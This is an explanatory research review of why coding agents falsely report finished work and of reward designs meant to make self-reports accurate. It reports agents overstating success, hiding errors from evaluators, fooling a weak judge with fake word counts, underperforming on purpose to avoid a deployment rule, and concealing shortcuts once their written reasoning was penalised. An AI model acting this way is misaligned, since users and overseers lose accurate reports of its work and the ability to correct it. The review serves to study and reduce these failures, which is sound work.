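Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They checked 435 work reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Of 339 such claims that agents had admitted after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent changed some code and said this would ensure that the missing database tables existed, but it had not established that the change worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table.

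In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents and found a lower rate. Nine of 61 final reports, or 15%, claimed completions that the agents' own records contradicted. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, so all the errors they found overstated success. If the agents had simply lost track of what they had done, some should also have reported failures that had not happened.

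In this research, the closest example of models avoiding evidence comes from one person's experience. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seemed reluctant to test whether a whole program worked, and preferred narrow tests of single parts that they could be confident of passing. He guesses that failed tests were associated with low reward in training, which would have taught the models to avoid checking. But he is less confident in this view than in his others, and adds that the models may just have poor judgement about testing. Nobody has yet run a controlled experiment in which an agent chooses whether to run the same free check on its own work and on someone else's.

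### Whether models reproduce human motivated reasoning

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of excuses and wishful conclusions, so they might have learned motivated reasoning too. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies with ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law and said how much they supported it. Some were told which party backed the law and that they would later have to justify their party loyalty, which moved their opinions towards the party's position. Others were told that they would have to justify their opinion, to prompt them to be accurate.

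Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions, and compared their average answers with people's across each study's conditions. If models reasoned as people do, conditions that raised support among people should also have raised it among models. They found no strong positive correlation for any model in any study. Of 40 combinations of model and study, 18 could not be compared because the model too often failed to answer. Only three of the other 22 showed a statistically significant positive correlation.

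This is weak evidence against the idea that models reproduce human motivated reasoning by default. The original studies appealed to people's party loyalties, but the models had none, because Pate and colleagues deliberately gave them no character to play in the main tests. They cite other work in which models showed similar biases after researchers assigned them traits such as a political affiliation. The studies also concern opinions about policy, and a model unaffected by party cues could still have learned from thousands of human work reports to end a report by saying the job is done.

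### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The remaining explanation starts with the person who judges the work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward function learned from their choices trains the model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when those people see only part of what the system did. The evaluator in their model forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Training then favours the policy with the highest apparent value:

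apparent value = average of (the evaluator's expected value, given what she sees).

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. For illustration, suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with a hidden error is worth −8 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. If the evaluator sees neither a success message nor an error, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, she values the lack of a message at −2 (0.25 × −8).

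| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 1 | 4 |

Training on her judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. This would happen as long as she thought the chance of a hidden failure was below 62.5%.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where an agent, compared with the truly best policy, increases the evaluator's average overestimate of its work and looks better as a result. In overjustification, the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimates but does worse work, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants in order to prove that it did something. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, compares the two to a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation,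 and repeatedly carrying the broom past parents who are trying to watch television is overjustification.

If each observation depends only on the state of the world, with no randomness, a policy that is best by the evaluator's judgement but not truly best must do at least one of these things. The reason is short. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

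The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. It must therefore have a larger overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller underestimate, which is overjustification.

This is a psychological game, because the agent's reward depends on what someone else believes about its work. As with the people choosing what colour to wear, the best move depends on what the onlooker learns after the last move. The evaluator's belief should also depend on how the agent behaves. If she knew that it always tries and always hides its errors, she would know that silence means failure and would value it at −8. The apparent value of hiding errors would then equal its true value, 1, and the agent would earn more by leaving them visible.

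So hiding errors is not stable against an evaluator who updates her beliefs as the policy changes. Leaving errors visible is stable if she would be suspicious enough of silence, although she would never see silence and so could not learn that suspicion from experience. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator is a perfect Bayesian who knows the policy exactly, a case they call unrealistic. By the average-belief rule, her judgements would then be right on average, and she could give correct feedback without watching. In training, the policy keeps changing while the learned reward function stays the same until someone collects new comparisons, so the agent can benefit from outdated beliefs.

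This game involves only the evaluator's psychology, and the agent does not need to have any idea of what the evaluator thinks. Emmons tells Filan that the definition deliberately ignores what goes on inside the agent. The agent can learn by trial and error that staying silent is rewarded.

### Weighing the explanations

Saving effort explains much of why models miss evidence. Models looked less when they lost points for looking, and agents given more room to reason made better use of what they found. But saving effort doesn't explain the false reports well, because writing "I read 40 of the 60 files" takes no more effort than writing "I read all the files". An agent that was only saving effort would do less work and say so, as agents did in about a fifth of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

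Inflated self-belief would explain some false reports better than others. The agent with the database problem had not tested its change, so it may well have expected the change to work. It is harder to see how an agent working alone could believe it had opened a file when the record in its context shows otherwise. Redwood Research reports that when Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically said at once that it had not. This suggests the information was available to the model, though the question may have prompted it to check its record for the first time.

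Language models could learn the habit of ending with a confident summary by imitation. This explanation has little direct support, but the political studies did not test that habit.

A reward that depends on the evaluator's belief best explains why a model would leave work unfinished and claim to have finished it. An evaluator who reads only the final report may rate an honest account of partial work below a false account of complete work. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Similarly, Yang and colleagues describe a model trained to predict the output of software tools that learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge went up, but its accuracy did not. They also cite a test in which persuasive text with no useful content won less than 1%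 of comparisons, so judges are not always this easy to fool.

Smyth and colleagues did not test whether such rewards cause overclaiming, and they offer another explanation, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes. If training tasks are short enough that the model always finishes them, saying "done" is always true and always rewarded. The model may then keep saying it on longer tasks it does not finish. They also report that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so either that training did not carry over to long but possible tasks, or something else sustains the behavior.

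### Which observation would tell them apart

The most informative experiment would compare an agent's report with a private estimate of how much it had done, while varying what the agent believes the evaluator can see. After the agent had reviewed only some of the files, researchers could give a copy of it the same record, ask how many files it had read, and tell it that the answer would not affect any grade. In half the runs, the agent would believe that the grader reads only its final report, and in the other half that the grader also checks the log of files it opened.

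| Explanation | Private estimate | Report if the grader sees only the report | Report if the grader also checks the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of effort | Accurate | Honest | Honest |
| Inflated self-belief | Too high | Claims too much | Claims too much |
| Imitation, or a habit from easy tasks | Accurate | Claims too much | Claims too much |
| Pursuit of the evaluator's approval | Accurate | Claims too much | Honest |

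Telling the agent about the grader in its instructions might not work. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes treated a stated grader preference as a trap and chose whatever they thought would pass the test. Their method of training on invented documents avoids much of this problem, but nobody has yet applied it to false claims that work is complete.

A result in the third row would not show where the habit came from. An evaluator with mistaken beliefs could have rewarded a false "done" so often that the agent now writes it no matter who is checking. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with a grader that reads only the report and the other with a grader that also reads the log. If only the first copy learned to overclaim, the cause would be that its grader couldn't read the log. If both copies overclaimed as much as the model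 did before this training, the habit would have to come from earlier training, such as training on human text or easier tasks.

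## Rewards that make accurate self-assessment pay

An agent can gain by exaggerating its success if its grader reads only the final report. Developers can remove that gain by comparing the report with what happened and rewarding accuracy. They can also reward confidence while penalising mistakes, and use simple algebra to calculate how much exaggeration remains.

### A bonus for confidence and a penalty for error

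A system has a true chance p of success and states a chance b. It receives a bonus of w × b and loses k times the squared difference between b and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The squared difference averages (b − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

w × b − k × (b − p)² − k × p(1 − p).

As with the pleasure and cost of optimism, the best b is the one at which a small increase adds as much to the penalty as to the bonus:

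b = p + w/(2k).

The table shows the best statements when k is 1. No statement can go above 1.

| Bonus for confidence, w | True chance 0.3 | True chance 0.6 | True chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

Even a tiny bonus for self-assessed success therefore leads a system to exaggerate its chance of success. Halving the bonus halves the exaggeration, as long as the stated chance stays below the limit of 1. A reader who knew w and k could subtract the exaggeration from most statements, but not from a statement of certainty. With w at 0.5, a system states certainty whenever its true chance is 75% or more, so the reader can't tell where in that range the true chance lies.

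The bonus doesn't give a Bayesian reasoner any reason to avoid free evidence, because Good's theorem still applies when the reasoner is choosing statements instead of actions. The mixed reward inflates what the reasoner says without changing its own estimate, p, which can stay accurate because the reasoner needs it to work out what to say.

### Paying for real success

The exaggeration disappears if the bonus depends on whether the work succeeded instead of on what the system said. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models this way. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. Writing c for 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

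reward = c − (q − c)².

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.64. The second term is a proper scoring rule, so reporting honest confidence gives the highest average reward for any given answer. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model reports p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct would therefore average 0.36, and one with a 30% chance would average 0.09. The model can't increase its average reward by choosing a worse answer just because it can predict the result more accurately.

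This reward should also encourage checking. At p = 0.5 the average reward is 0.25, but a check with no penalty that revealed whether the answer was right would raise it to 0.5, even if the model could not correct a mistake. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.5 with or without the check. The models in these experiments had no separate check to run or skip, so this is only a prediction.

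Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also measured separation, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

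| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation (0.5 is chance) | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On mathematics, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Prompting explains little of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The calibration-trained model still had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

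Training made the model's confidence much more informative, but its error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets was still high. On those datasets, it sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 1.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) identifies a possible conflict between training a model to answer correctly and training it to state its confidence accurately. If a model is overconfident on average but more confident when it is right, training that lowers its confidence also tends to make its right answers less common. The conflict seems to have been mild for Damani and colleagues, perhaps because their model stated its confidence as a separate number. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence a model states while still reasoning.

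### Giving up on hard questions

A larger penalty for inaccurate confidence can give a model a higher reward for failing on purpose than for trying. If the penalty has weight k and the model honestly reports its chance of success, p, its average reward is p − k × p(1 − p). With k at 2 and a 30% chance of success, this is −0.12. The model could instead get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With k at 2, failing on purpose is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

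Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the squared penalty creates no such incentive if k is at most 1. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it grows without limit as a model approaches certainty in a wrong answer. If this penalty is combined at full weight with a reward of 1 for correctness, a model does better by giving up when its chance of being correct is below about 65%.

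They tested these predictions on a model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on their version of HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and squared penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
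| Squared penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 2, the model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers to easy questions and less than half as many to hard ones. It inflated its calibration by doing worse work, in some cases answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

A weight of 2 did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Removing the incentive did not guarantee good training. One reward that passes Tan and colleagues' mathematical test still reduced accuracy on the easy problems in the second set from 53% to 33%.

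An agent that chooses its own tasks could avoid difficult ones without failing on purpose. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a task with a 90% chance of success yields an average reward of 0.81, and one with a 50% chance yields 0.25. A reward for correctness alone would give 0.9 and 0.5, so the calibration term makes the easy task relatively more attractive. Developers can avoid this by assigning the tasks themselves or giving larger rewards for difficult ones.

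### Forecasting failure and forecasting the world

A model can also become well calibrated without learning much about its own work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent with 7 billion parameters whose average confidence was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of its steps succeeded. Four rewards based on squared error lowered its confidence to between 8% and 16%. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a calibration error of zero, but its statements wouldn't help anyone identify the steps likely to succeed. The agent's ability to separate successes from failures also improved, by 0.05 to 0.10 early in the tasks, so it learned something about individual attempts too.

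In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), the model predicts whether its action will succeed, and the training algorithm changes the weight it gives an attempt when the prediction doesn't match the outcome.

Rewards of this kind can also train an agent to look for evidence. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents forecast real events, and their reward is the negative of their squared error. Training treats their search queries as actions, so it can reinforce searches that lead to better forecasts. The agents' forecasts improved over eight days of training. This doesn't show that they would look as hard for flaws in their own work, because they were forecasting outside events.

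### Self-evaluation checked by a verifier

A mathematical proof has no single final answer to compare with an answer key, so a developer needs another way to check whether a model has judged its own proof correctly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a separate verifier to do this. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

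The verifier could still get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported were real. Adding the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making its proof scores less accurate.

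The model that writes the proofs needed similar training. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its new reward, provided it followed the required format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis.

Accuracy here is 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's score and the verifier's. If the analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows.

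| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw in a proof earns some reward, but fixing it earns much more. Giving up is never the best strategy, because even a small chance of a complete proof raises the average reward.

However, the reward does not train the model to express degrees of doubt, because an absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule for probabilities. If a proof is either complete or fatally flawed, the model does best by calling it complete whenever it is more than 50% sure, so its best verdict is the same at 60% as at 99%.

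The trained model could use its self-assessments to improve its work. Shao and colleagues had it revise proofs until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit, and the average quality rose as they allowed more rounds. When it used its own scores to choose the best of 32 proofs, its choices were much better than average. With far more computing power, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts checked those proofs, but the results reflect the whole system, including 64 verification attempts per proof, so they don't show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed.

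This arrangement depends on the verifier's accuracy. In the last two rounds of training, automated checks entirely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but the model that writes the proofs could still be rewarded for an error that the verifier shares.

### Honest reports with their own reward

In the self-grading experiment, separating the grade from the reward removed only part of the grade inflation, because nothing rewarded accurate grades. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to keep a model's report from affecting the reward for its work, while also rewarding the report for honesty.

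After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives another message requesting a "confession". The model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and receive another for admitting it.

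In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had broken instructions half the time, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations.

A more revealing experiment used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The task was to write sentences with specified word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. Its true accuracy on the task fell, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

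Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the same judge could reward cheating on a task but honesty in the confession that follows. If honest work has a 10% chance of passing a test and cheating has a 50% chance, cheating earns more reward. In the confession, denying the cheating might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can point to exactly what it did, and if the judge accepts this admission 90% of the time, honesty earns more. The argument holds only if a true report is easier to support than a false one.

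Training models to confess works less well for mistakes they don't know about. According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had missed an error. The method is therefore better at correcting inflated reports than inflated beliefs. In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues found that training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour in most tests. Admissions seemed to become less common in a test of deliberate underperformance, where a rule barred high-scoring models from deployment. This was mainly because models admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say they had done so to avoid the rule.

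Confessions also leave the original answer unchanged, so a user who reads only that answer can still see a false claim that the work is complete. A confession may also omit problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### Reading the estimate from a frozen copy

If a reward depends on a probe's reading, training may change the model's internal activity without improving its work. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reduced this danger by applying the probe to a frozen copy of the original model while the copy processed text written by the model being trained.

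The aim was to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims, in long answers by the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled claims as supported or not, and probes learned to predict these labels from the frozen model's activity. When a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, the model in training had to maintain, withdraw or correct it. Other probes estimated whether a withdrawal or correction had solved the problem, and this estimate was the main part of the reward. The rest came from the original model's judgements of whether the text was readable and relevant.

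The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide that figure into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its answer makes the model more careful later on | 35 |
| The corrections themselves resolve false claims | 13 |

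The trained model therefore achieved the 58% reduction with help from probes that flag its claims and choose the best of 32 attempted corrections. On its own, it improved by 10%. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and with corrections placed in its answers, so training explains only part of the total. The trained model did not improve simply by making fewer claims. It made 63.4 per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 before training, and 59.1 with corrections in the text.

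Many errors remained. The probes detected 56% of the hallucinations, and the model failed to deal properly with 42% of those. The main practical advantage is cost, since computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

Freezing the copy prevents the model from earning reward by changing its own internal activity, because the probe never reads that activity during reward calculations. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the copy, as it might with any fixed grader. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this, but they accept that more training might change the result. Freezing also preserves the copy's mistakes. If the copy's activity makes a popular falsehood look true, the model can earn reward for repeating it.

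*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) illustrates why it matters which model the probe reads. In its experiments, models trained on a mix of questions, some with answers that could be derived from the information given and some without, and some models learned to bluff on the underivable ones. In ten such runs, a probe fitted to the models' activity before training still ranked the two kinds of question well, with a separation of 0.92 to 0.99. But it gave underivable questions positive scores on average, which on its original scale meant "derivable". A reward based on whether the score was positive would therefore have been inflated, even though nobody had trained the models to fool the probe.

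### Outcomes that nobody can check

All these methods need an external measure to compare the self-assessment with, and the model learns to predict that measure. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers as correct only if they matched the expected wording exactly. If a model is 90% sure of an answer but expects a correct answer to fail this test one time in ten, it does best to state 81% confidence, which accurately predicts the mark but understates the answer's chance of being right.

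The error can go the other way when people judge work they see only in part. Suppose an agent's work is complete half the time, and the evaluator accepts all the complete work and 40% of the rest. An agent rewarded for predicting the evaluator's verdict should state 70%. A proper scoring rule cannot correct this, because it scores predictions against the evaluator's verdicts, and some of those are wrong. Developers can wait for the answer to a question about the future, but for a long review or a new scientific idea, they may have to pay experts to check a sample, and the reward will be only as accurate as those checks.

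### Changing what a model says

Pressure on a model's statements can also change the statements without changing the behaviour they describe. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to taking shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

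Confessions avoid this pressure because an admission never lowers the model's reward. A developer who later used confessions to decide which answers to penalise would restore the pressure, since the model could then avoid penalties by admitting less.
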